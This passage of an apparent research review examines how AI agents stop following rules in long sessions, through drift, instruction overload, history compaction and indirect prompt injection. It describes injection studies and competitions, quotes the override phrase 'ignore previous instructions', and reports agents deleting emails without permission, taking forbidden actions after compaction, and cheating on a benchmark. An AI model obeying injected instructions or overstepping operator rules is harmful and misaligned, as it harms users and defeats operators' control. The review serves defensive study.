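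GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the results section says the rate halved, which would put it at about 40%. DeepSeek-V3.1 was steadier. Its refusal rate dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped as the prompt approached the model's limit. GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout.

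Grok 4 Fast refused less often but did not become more dangerous in this test, because its ability to complete tasks collapsed at the same time. With 200,000 tokens of padding, it could no longer carry out the harmful requests it accepted. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals do not clearly show that it became safer, because the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. A small share of refusals came after the agent had started work, when it might already have gathered information or called a tool.

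The results show that a refusal rate measured on short prompts may be too high or too low for long ones. However, random tokens are unlike anything a working agent reads, and the results can't show whether a model would keep following an operator's rules, because those rules exist only in the context.

### Drift over a long conversation

Researchers use the term drift for a gradual departure from instructions over a dialogue. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drifted significantly from the system prompt within eight rounds of conversation. They proposed decaying attention as one cause.

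*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found a similar decline with real users. It examined an agent that helped people reflect, with a system prompt that limited each reply to two sentences. The share of replies that kept to the limit fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. This evidence is closer to deployment than a scripted test. But later turns also involved heavier work, so the agent may have written longer replies because the conversation called for them.

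In *SEQUOR*, a more tightly controlled study, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated users who asked 11 models everyday questions over 50 turns and gave them rules drawn from real chats, such as not to use pronouns. Because the rules came from users, the study tests long dialogues rather than system prompts. With one rule given in the first turn, accuracy fell by 26% on average by the last turn, and with three it fell by 38%. The best model was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose accuracy fell by at most 12% with one rule and 25% with three.

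The largest drop, 63%, came when the users introduced three rules one at a time. That figure overstates the drift, because a reply had to follow every active rule to count as correct, and the number of active rules rose from one to three. Another model judged the replies, and it was right about 94% of the time when tested on answers with known results. The software also discarded the oldest turns when a conversation exceeded a model's context window, so some late failures could involve rules that were no longer in the context.

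Some models hardly drift at all. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), GPT-4.1 kept to its constraints over four turns of mounting pressure to change style, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B began to exceed its word limit on the second turn. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o kept all 12 tracked facts correct for at least 140 turns and a DeepSeek model did so for 200. The facts came up repeatedly in those conversations, and the test asked the models to summarise them. The result is good evidence that models can still access the original text, but it doesn't show that they would act on it.

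### Restating the rules

To tell operators how long they can rely on a rule, Gamage defines a "safe turn depth". This is the turn at which compliance falls to 50% in sessions with the cloud tools added, estimated by drawing a straight line between the two nearest tested turns. Mistral Large 3 followed the bullet-point rule in 53.3% of summaries at turn 10 and 36.7% at turn 13, which gives

10 + 3 × (53.3 − 50) / (53.3 − 36.7) ≈ 10.6 turns

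"Safe" is a poor name for this measure, because about half of the summaries already break the rule at turn 10.6. No operator would accept that failure rate for a ban on revealing passwords. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 to 16.7 turns.

The other models' figures are even harder to use. Gamage gives Qwen 3.5 a depth of 7.1 turns, but that figure matches the sessions without the cloud tools. With the tools, its compliance was only 10% at turn 5. Nemotron 120B's compliance was below 50% at every depth tested, but because it never crossed from above 50% to below it, the model gets a depth of more than 25. An operator who compared only the three depths would therefore pick Nemotron as the safest model.

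Gamage recommends restating the prohibitions before a session reaches the safe depth, at least every ten turns for Mistral Large 3 and every seven for Qwen 3.5. Gamage also claims in the abstract that this restores compliance. The proposal is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. None of the three arms restated the prohibitions, and the paper reports no compliance rate for sessions in which they were restated.

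*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark in which formatting requirements build up over a dialogue of up to 20 turns. Three models followed 81% of the requirements at the first turn but only 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. This suggests that much of the loss occurred because the requirements were scattered through the dialogue, rather than because the models were unable to carry them out.

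In Mittal's experiments, compliance reached between 90% and 100% when the prompt stated the rule prominently and ended with a reminder. This comparison overstates the reminder's effect, though, because the new prompt also left out the writing task that originally accompanied the rule. The Llama model in *Drift No More?* went back under its word limit as soon as the user repeated the constraints.

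Reminders may need repeating. When the simulated users in Canaverde and colleagues' conversations replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, then fell faster than it had the first time. A harness can insert reminders automatically, and they take up little of the context. Restating the support agent's entire 1,500-token system prompt every ten steps would add 4,500 tokens over 30 steps, or 3% of its 150,000-token context. None of these studies tested reminders against an attacker's instructions, so they support using reminders to counter forgetting but not to defend against attacks.

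### More rules at once

A context can also contain too many instructions. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words, with each word counting as one instruction. With 500 instructions, even the best models included only 68% of the words, and models tended to favour the earlier ones.

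That ceiling is now much higher. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI applications, repeated the test for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models it tried still scored 100% at 500 words. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while Claude Opus 4.7 had fallen to about 50% at that length. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750.

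Instructions to include words from a list are unusually easy to follow, because the list works as a checklist and including one word rarely makes it harder to include another. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on more varied sets of 10 to 160 rules, such as word counts, forbidden words and exact opening and closing text. With 80 or more rules, no model produced a single answer that followed every rule.

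The two results are more compatible than they look, because Eliav counted an answer only if it broke no rule. A model that follows each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time will satisfy all of them in fewer than 2% of answers. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found the same gap on a smaller scale. Models followed individual instructions fairly well but increasingly failed to follow all of them together. The stricter measure matters to agent operators if any one violation could be serious.

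Instructions can also conflict with each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that conflicts between pairs of instructions became more common as the number of instructions grew. For example, limits on total words, total sentences and words per sentence are easy to meet two at a time but harder to meet all at once. A model that breaks one of these limits may have done so because of the conflict, not because it lost track of the limit.

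*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) also provides little evidence about whether agents forget instructions in a long context, despite its title. Coding agents built the same web service under increasingly detailed requirements for its architecture, database and database library. Among the more capable combinations of agent and model, the share of functional checks that the finished program passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points between the loosest and strictest specifications. GPT-5.2 fell from 78% to 48%. The added requirements hurt performance, but a program with a prescribed database structure is harder to write correctly even when the agent remembers every requirement.

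Putting rules in the system prompt doesn't reliably give them more force. With 160 rules, Eliav found that two of the five models complied better when the rules were in the system prompt and two when they were in the user's message. An operator would have to test the particular model, preferably over a full session, because a better average can hide a decline. In McMillan's sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 added the required comment to 82% of functions, compared with 68% for Sonnet 4.6 under the same rule file, yet its compliance fell more steeply as it wrote more. Opus 4.7 also ran on a newer version of Claude Code with extra reasoning switched on, so the difference may not come from the model. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and near-perfect retrieval at a million tokens doesn't establish whether those models would still obey a prohibition after a hundred steps.

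## How summarising the history deletes rules

In the previous section, models followed rules less reliably even though the rules were still in the context. Compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary, can remove a rule altogether if the summary leaves it out. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), information lost this way no longer reaches the model in later steps. A model that reads long contexts better still can't follow a rule that is missing from its context.

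### From full history to summary

Anthropic's developer page *Compaction* describes the usual sequence. When the input passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default, the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. The invented support agent has just reached that threshold. On later requests, the API drops every message before the summary.

Under the default prompt, the summary should let the model "continue to make progress towards solving the task in a future context". It should contain anything helpful, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but the prompt doesn't mention rules.

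Suppose the engineer told the support agent early on not to restart the payment servers without asking. Thirty steps later, a useful summary would cover the error the agent found, the files it changed and the test it has to run next. If nothing so far has called for a restart, the rule has not affected that work and has no connection to the next step, so a model summarising what it needs to continue has little reason to include it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation, that the model can continue the task without the rules, though it may not do so correctly.

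### Which messages survive

Most documented harnesses keep the system prompt when they shorten the history. Microsoft's Agent Framework always keeps system messages, according to the company's *Compaction*. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, keeps both the system messages and the input messages that set the task, according to the institute's own *Compaction*. Anthropic's interface takes the system prompt separately from the conversation, so dropping old messages doesn't remove it.

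User messages have less protection. Microsoft's summarising method keeps the four most recent groups of messages by default and sends older ones to a second model, preferably a smaller and faster one, though the default prompt does ask for user preferences. An example in OpenAI's reference pages shows the user's message in plain text, followed by an encrypted summary. An earlier version of the company's guide, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, said that all user messages would be kept word for word. The current guide says only that the new context can include some items from the old one. Because people can't read the encrypted summary, an operator can't directly check whether it still contains a policy that the agent read in a file.

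Anthropic's newer *Compaction overview* page says developers can keep recent turns word for word, and suggests they write their own prompt if the default summary drops something a later turn needs. A developer may not notice that an instruction is missing until the agent has acted without it. Among the coding agents whose source code *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined, only Gemini CLI checked its own summaries, using an extra model call each time.

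### The Governance Decay experiment

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often compaction leads an agent to break a rule. In each simulated session, the agent receives a policy during the conversation, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and works through a long series of harmless requests. The user then asks for something the policy forbids and supplies everything the agent needs to do it. A program inspects the resulting tool call and counts a violation if, for example, the email's recipient is outside the company.

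Five of the nine tasks involve company-specific rules about otherwise normal actions. These rules restrict who the agent can email, what language it writes in, where it posts status reports, which region it deploys software to and how much it spends. The other four involve general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database or not disclosing a customer's social security number.

The main experiment covered seven models and seven conditions, with three repetitions of each task, for a total of 1,323 sessions. Each condition therefore has 189 sessions, or 27 per model. The table shows the percentage of sessions with a violation in three of the conditions.

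| Model | Rule never given | Rule visible | After one compaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 47 | 0 | 30 |

Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in only 47% of sessions, so compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek and Kimi took the action more often after compaction than when they had never received the rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule. However, DeepSeek took the action in 16 sessions after compaction and 10 without the rule, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall increase in violations after compaction is much more certain. In a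 larger run with five of the models, it was 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

Every session behind the 30% figure ended with a request for exactly what the rule prohibited, so the figure doesn't estimate how often working agents break rules. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) ran 90 trials with five models and a neutral final request. No model proposed a forbidden action, even in trials where the rule had disappeared or changed meaning. A missing rule does harm only if the agent has some reason to do what the rule prohibited.

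### The summariser and the agent

A language model judged whether the summaries in Chen's experiment still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% in the 90 sessions where the rule survived and 38% in the 315 where it didn't. The sessions came from five models, and some included hostile content. In the main experiment, hostile content aimed at the summary didn't raise the average violation rate above that of ordinary compaction, but versions tuned to individual models caused more violations in a smaller test.

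Summaries that omit the rule might also be worse in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the omission caused the violations. A direct test with GLM-5.1 is more convincing. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

GLM-5.1 also committed no violations in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so length is an unlikely cause in these short sessions. But 5,900 tokens is only 4% of the support agent's context, and the test used one model, so it can't show whether models would still follow the rule at 150,000 tokens.

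Chen separated the two jobs by having one model write the summary and another continue from it. The table gives the percentage of violations on the five company rules, with 15 sessions for each pair of models.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

With GLM's summaries, no model broke the rule in more than 13% of sessions. GLM itself broke it in 53% of sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's summary, so its perfect score in the main experiment depended on its own good summaries. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent, so Chen goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. Still, an operator who follows Microsoft's advice to use a smaller model for summaries should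 test that model's summaries for missing rules, even if the main agent has a good safety record.

### Short summaries and long histories

The main experiment set a tight word limit for its summaries. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15 in a separate test, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main result of 30% is therefore what one would expect from very short summaries. Chen argues that developers do compact aggressively to save tokens. However, Anthropic's default prompt sets no word limit.

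A longer summary may also have far more history to cover. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted user instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. The summaries stayed about the same length as the history grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. On one set of agent sessions, the share of instructions kept started at about 90% and fell as the history grew. The loss may depend on how much history each word of the summary has to represent. If so, Chen's short sessions don't necessarily exaggerate the problem.

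The 17% figure is limited because most of the summarisers were small open models and the team built many of the histories by joining separate conversations, so an instruction from the first conversation could look irrelevant to everything after it. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the set of histories. In a test of 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, no summariser kept more than 28.6%.

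Salle and colleagues examined stronger models on longer tasks, including the program-rebuilding test ProgramBench. Its instructions forbid copying the original program, using the internet and wrapping the original in new code. The summarisation prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still left out about one of these three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule was unlikely to return.

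On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. These figures don't measure misconduct. In the runs where agents cheated, they had begun before the first summary, so the lost rules can't explain why.

Ordinary users' instructions survived more often. In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary kept 81% of the 269 instructions that Salle and colleagues identified. It lost only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change. An agent can often recover a lost feature requirement from the code it has already written, but it can't recover a ban on touching a particular file that way, because the code contains no record of the ban.

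The gap between 17% and 81% is probably due to both stronger summarisers and more relevant instructions. In the real sessions, most instructions concerned the work in progress, whereas Wang and colleagues had inserted theirs into unrelated material. The higher figure may be the better guide to everyday coding, but it is an average, and instructions that restrict an agent were lost more often.

### Which rules are at risk

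In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules and by 6 points for general safety norms. The largest increase, 67 points, was for a rule to write emails only in English. Violations did not increase for disclosing a social security number or switching off audit logs. A model trained to refuse such requests can still refuse them after the written rule is deleted, but training doesn't teach it that a particular company caps purchases at $100. A safety test that used only plainly dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the effect.

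The rule's location matters just as much. Chen tested the five company rules on three models and found that violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when it was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in a tool output. The support agent's ban on sending customer data outside the company is in its system prompt, so it should survive compaction in a harness that keeps that prompt. The engineer's instruction about restarting servers could disappear, as could any policy the agent read from a file, like Gamage's eight formatting rules.

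Whether an agent keeps following a rule seems to depend mainly on whether the harness keeps the original message. In Chen's comparison of four methods, the worst was simple truncation, which deletes the oldest messages and rewrites nothing. It led to violations in 38% of sessions, compared with 26% for summaries. A method that always kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule, led to none. These results don't fit the claim in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that rules are lost because the history is rewritten, not because it is shortened.

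Existing software can cause more rule violations than the experimental harness. With the summariser from LangMem, a library that manages agents' memory, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 sessions and GLM in 70%. Repeated compaction also increases violations. In another of Chen's tests, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

### Pinning the rules

If compaction does harm by deleting rules, the harness can restore them. Chen calls this constraint pinning. The harness stores the exact wording of each rule outside the text it summarises, adds it back to the context after every compaction and checks that it is still there. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

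Pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models, both with ordinary compaction and with the hostile content from the main experiment. It didn't make the agents overcautious. In 84 sessions where the user asked for something the rules allowed, such as a purchase under the limit, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of the requests, compared with 90% for agents with the rule in an uncompacted context. Pinning also worked when the harness pinned the relevant rule alongside 15 others.

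The paper's abstract gives the 0% result, and later sections describe how pinning fails. A message that impersonated the operator and claimed to replace the pinned policy led to violations in 17% of sessions. It worked because it was in the recent part of the context, which the harness hadn't summarised. Labelling the pinned rules as the operator's and saying that nothing in the conversation could change them reduced the rate only to 10%. The label is only text in the context, like the forged message, so Chen concludes that a full solution needs a separate operator channel that attackers can't write to.

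A restored rule may also conflict with the summary, which can describe the forbidden action as the agent's job. Wang and colleagues had an agent suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted emails without permission in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

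The harness also has to identify which sentences are rules. Chen notes that pinning works only for rules that can be quoted, which excludes anything the user only implied. Wang and colleagues automated the identification with a small model that reads each user message and adds any standing instruction to a list. The list kept over 90% of the instructions, and the agent's compliance on multiple-choice tests rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Because the small model reads only user messages, it would miss a policy in a file. If it also read tool outputs, it might pin an attacker's instruction.

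SafeContext, which Santos-Grueiro developed independently, adds similar protection to every step at which the harness assembles the context. It first sorts the text into rules and data, then reserves part of the token budget for the rules so that a long log can't push them out. When space is short, it repeats the rules near the user's latest request. Finally, it checks whether each rule still applies to the right person, action and object. This covers cases that a search for missing text would overlook, such as a summary that might turn "delete the files only if verification succeeds" into advice to clean up when appropriate.

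Santos-Grueiro tested SafeContext on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with the entire context limited to 260 tokens. SafeContext did slightly better than truncation, but most of the gain disappeared when it was compared with a stronger form of compaction that already organised the history by type. The models often broke rules even with SafeContext. Such a small budget makes the competition for space easy to study, but the results are weak evidence about agents with 150,000 tokens of context.

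A revised version of the paper adds a simpler safeguard for cases where the rules themselves don't fit. In 25 of 48 overload tests, a harness that pinned its rules carried on with an incomplete set without warning. When it first checked that every active rule fitted, it stopped in those 25 cases. The check makes the agent less available, but the operator finds out that a rule is missing before the agent acts.

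## How reading more outside content raises the odds of an injection

An instruction hidden in outside text can lead an agent to break its rules, and the more outside text the agent reads, the more likely it is to come across one. How fast the risk grows depends on how common injections are, how often agents obey them and how long the text stays in the context.

### The exposure formula

Suppose an agent reads *n* outside items, such as web pages or tickets. Each item contains an injection with probability *q*, and the agent obeys an injection it reads with probability *a*. A single item then leads to a successful attack with probability *qa*. If the items are independent, all *n* pass without a successful attack with probability (1 − *qa*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

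1 − (1 − *qa*)^*n*

If each item has a probability *q* = 0.001 of containing an injection and the agent obeys an injection with probability *a* = 0.05, the risk of a successful injection is 0.05% for 10 items and 2% for 400. While the risk is small, it is close to *n* × *q* × *a*, where *n* is the number of items, so reading 40 times as many items makes the risk about 40 times as high. Halving the number of items lowers the risk about as much as switching to a model that obeys injections half as often.

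An item of outside content is loosely defined. Anthropic notes that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script could carry malicious instructions, so a single page with several advertisements may count as several items.

### Why the items are not independent

The formula treats every injection as an independent attempt, but many are near-copies of each other. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 injections in web pages and server responses, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. An agent that ignores one copy will probably ignore the next. In the extreme case, if every injection had the same wording and there were a 5% chance that this wording worked on the agent at all, reading more copies would not raise the odds above 5%.

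| Items read | Risk if injections are independent | Risk if injections are identical |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 400 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 5% |

If all the injections are identical, the risk never exceeds 5%, however much the agent reads. So if most attackers copy each other, the formula overestimates the risk of reading very large amounts of text.

It can also badly understate the danger, because an agent reads the pages its search returns, not a random sample of the web, and an attacker can write a page to match the search. Suppose an attacker knows the error message that a common payment library prints, and publishes a page with that message as its title, followed by a plausible fix and an instruction for AI agents. When the invented support agent looks up the error, few other pages match it as closely, so the search returns the attacker's. For that item *q*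 is close to 1. If *a* is still 5%, this one page carries as much risk as about 1,000 average ones, and cutting the search results from 400 to 10 doesn't help if the attacker's page ranks first.

Khodayari and colleagues found 1,716 injections in structured data objects, most of them in a format websites use to describe their pages to search engines. Whoever put them there evidently wanted software to read them, but the placement doesn't show that anyone wrote the pages to match a particular search.

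### How long an injection stays in the context

A harness normally keeps tool output in the context, so the agent rereads an injection at every later step. If the agent had a 1% chance of obeying the injection at each step, and the steps were independent, its chance of obeying at least once in 50 steps would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

The steps are not independent, because the same model reads nearly the same text each time. A model that ignores an injection at one step will probably ignore it at the next, so the risk after 50 steps could be little more than 1%. But some injections become more dangerous with time, such as an instruction to copy a stranger into the next email, which can't work until the agent has an email to send.

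*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that injected instructions that persist in an agent's context give attackers repeated chances, and proposes a defence that keeps raw tool output out of the main agent's context. The evidence comes from undefended agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The table gives attack success rates by the number of rounds of tool use and by the round in which the injection first appeared.

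| Rounds in the run | Injection in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 15.87% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26% | 35.00% | 0% | – |
| 4 | 60.53% | 15.38% | 5.88% | 0% |

Earlier injections succeeded more often, but the number of remaining rounds doesn't explain the results well. Injections with exactly one round left succeeded 16%, 35% and 6% of the time, depending on the length of the run. Injections in round 2 succeeded less often in four-round runs than in three-round runs, although they had more rounds left.

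The zeros for the last round may result from how rounds are counted. An attack usually makes the agent call another tool. If that call counts as a round, a successful attack in the last round adds a round and moves the run to another row. The groups also contain different tasks, and some may be small, since 5.88% could be one success in 17. A better test would use the same injection in every run and have the harness delete it after one step in half the runs.

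In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) directly controlled where the injection appeared, though in only 20 scenarios. An agent could complete each scenario with three tool calls, and Rashidi added the same injection to the output of one of the first five calls. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

| Position of the injection | Successes in 20 runs | Runs that ended before the injection | Success rate when the agent reached it |
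|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 67% (12 of 18) |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 57% (4 of 7) |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 29% (2 of 7) |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 0% (0 of 4) |
| 5 | 0 | 19 | 0% (0 of 1) |

The overall rate fell from 60% to 0%, mostly because the agent had finished its task before it reached the later injections. Among the runs where it reached them, the decline could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence about exposure (whether the agent reads an injection at all) than about persistence.

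Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool output, since 12 of the 18 successful attacks came through it. That makes sense for three-step tasks, but if an agent opens 30 files, 29 would go unchecked. Rashidi's paper contradicts itself on whether longer runs are riskier. The abstract describes the success rate as stable across limits of three, five and seven turns, but a chart shows 10% at three turns and 65% at five and seven. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed no injections, wherever they were placed, partly because it resisted them and partly because it called fewer tools.

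### How often agents obey

The largest test of *a* is a three-week public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

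Each scenario began partway through a conversation in which an agent was doing something harmless. Participants wrote text for one fixed place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and not mention it in its final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

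Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools such as email and shopping services were the most vulnerable, at 4.82%, followed by agents that operated a graphical interface (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). This order varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were both most vulnerable when using a graphical interface, where Gemini's rate was 16.2%. More capable models were not reliably safer, as the correlation between scores on a science test and attack success was weak and not statistically significant.

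Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most real attackers know less. But the rates also include every failed draft, and a real attacker can practise on a copy of the model and publish only the version that works. When the team reran successful attacks on the same model, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Many attackers also don't need to hide what they did. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, which counts only attempts that also hid the action. *a* could therefore be far higher than 8.5% for an attacker who has tested the attack.

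The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, they found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The attacks that succeeded against it worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Willison has made the same point about filters that catch 99% of attacks, since an attacker will look for the other 1% and needs only one of them to steal data.

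Developers' own tests show lower injection rates for newer models, but the results depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Digital Applied (2026) gives the coding results for Claude Fable 5, from June, and The Decoder covers Claude Opus 5, from July.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
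|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
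| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, in Anthropic's own software | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Repeated injection attempts against Opus 4.6 were far from independent. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 30 tries more than 99% of the time, but the actual rate after 200 tries was 78.6%. Attacks seem to fail almost every time in some situations and succeed within a few tries in others.

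The coding figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are harder to interpret because an attack's success rate can be measured per attempt or per scenario. If Fable 5's 0.41% were the chance of success for each independent attempt, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, Fable 5 is very hard to attack.

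Anthropic says that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 more in resisting injection than in any other area of agent safety, and the results for browsing and Gray Swan's test support that. A score of zero in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The score was also measured in Anthropic's own browsing software, with any protections it includes, so an operator who runs the same model in a different harness may get a worse result.

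Whether the support agent faces single or repeated injection attempts depends on who can write to it. An attacker who writes a web page may get only one attempt, when the agent happens to visit, but a customer who can open 200 tickets gets 200 attempts and can learn from the agent's earlier replies.

### How common injections are on the web

Khodayari and colleagues also provide the best measurement of *q*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Many matches came from articles and tutorials about prompt injection, so the team reviewed the matches, partly by hand, and found that fewer than half were real injections. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The *q* of 0.001 in the earlier example is more than 100 times higher than this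 rate.

The estimate is a lower bound. The search would miss injections with unusual wording or in other languages, pages that require a login, and websites that show an injection only to AI agents. But an agent may never see some of the injections that the team counted. More than half of the affected pages in the full collection had the injection in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, and many harnesses pass only the page's text to the agent.

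The injections were also very unevenly spread, with all 9,676 affected pages on 285 of nearly 25 million websites. They were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, though some categories there, including job listings and shopping, had higher rates. Most agents will therefore encounter none, but an agent that works through an affected site could encounter hundreds.

The team tested these injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them. Small open models followed the injected instructions in 4.2% of runs, and closed models, such as OpenAI's, did so in 0.6%. The rate was highest (3.9%) when models received only the page's plain text, perhaps because the full code reveals that the instruction was hidden. It was only 0.2% when they received the server's full response, but this was partly because about a quarter of those runs failed when the input was too long for some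 models' context windows.

If *q* = 1/124,000 and *a* = 0.6%, an agent that reads 400 random web pages has a 0.002% chance of obeying an injection, or about one in 50,000. A company that ran a million such tasks could expect about 20 successful injections. Most would do little damage, since the most common injection was an instruction to return random numbers, and many others were meant to stop AI systems from copying a site's content. Of the 15,387 injections, only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or a system prompt, and 157 were attempts to run commands, such as one to delete a database.

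When Google scanned Common Crawl, it found a similar mix of pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated, and one looked like a website author's experiment. But malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and at that pace they would triple in a year. Google doesn't say how common they were at the start, and it left social media for a separate study.

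The count also depends on what qualifies as an injection. Andrews (2026) examined 217 million web responses in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a study for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. Andrews found 7,959 sites that sent headers aimed at AI agents, but counted only 30 injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues found 5,408 injections in headers in a collection about six times as large. They counted every header that matched one of their phrases, and they counted each page separately, although one site can send the same header with thousands of pages. Signals Corps also checked llms.txt files, which give AI systems information about a site, and found two injection attempts across 113,457 sites.

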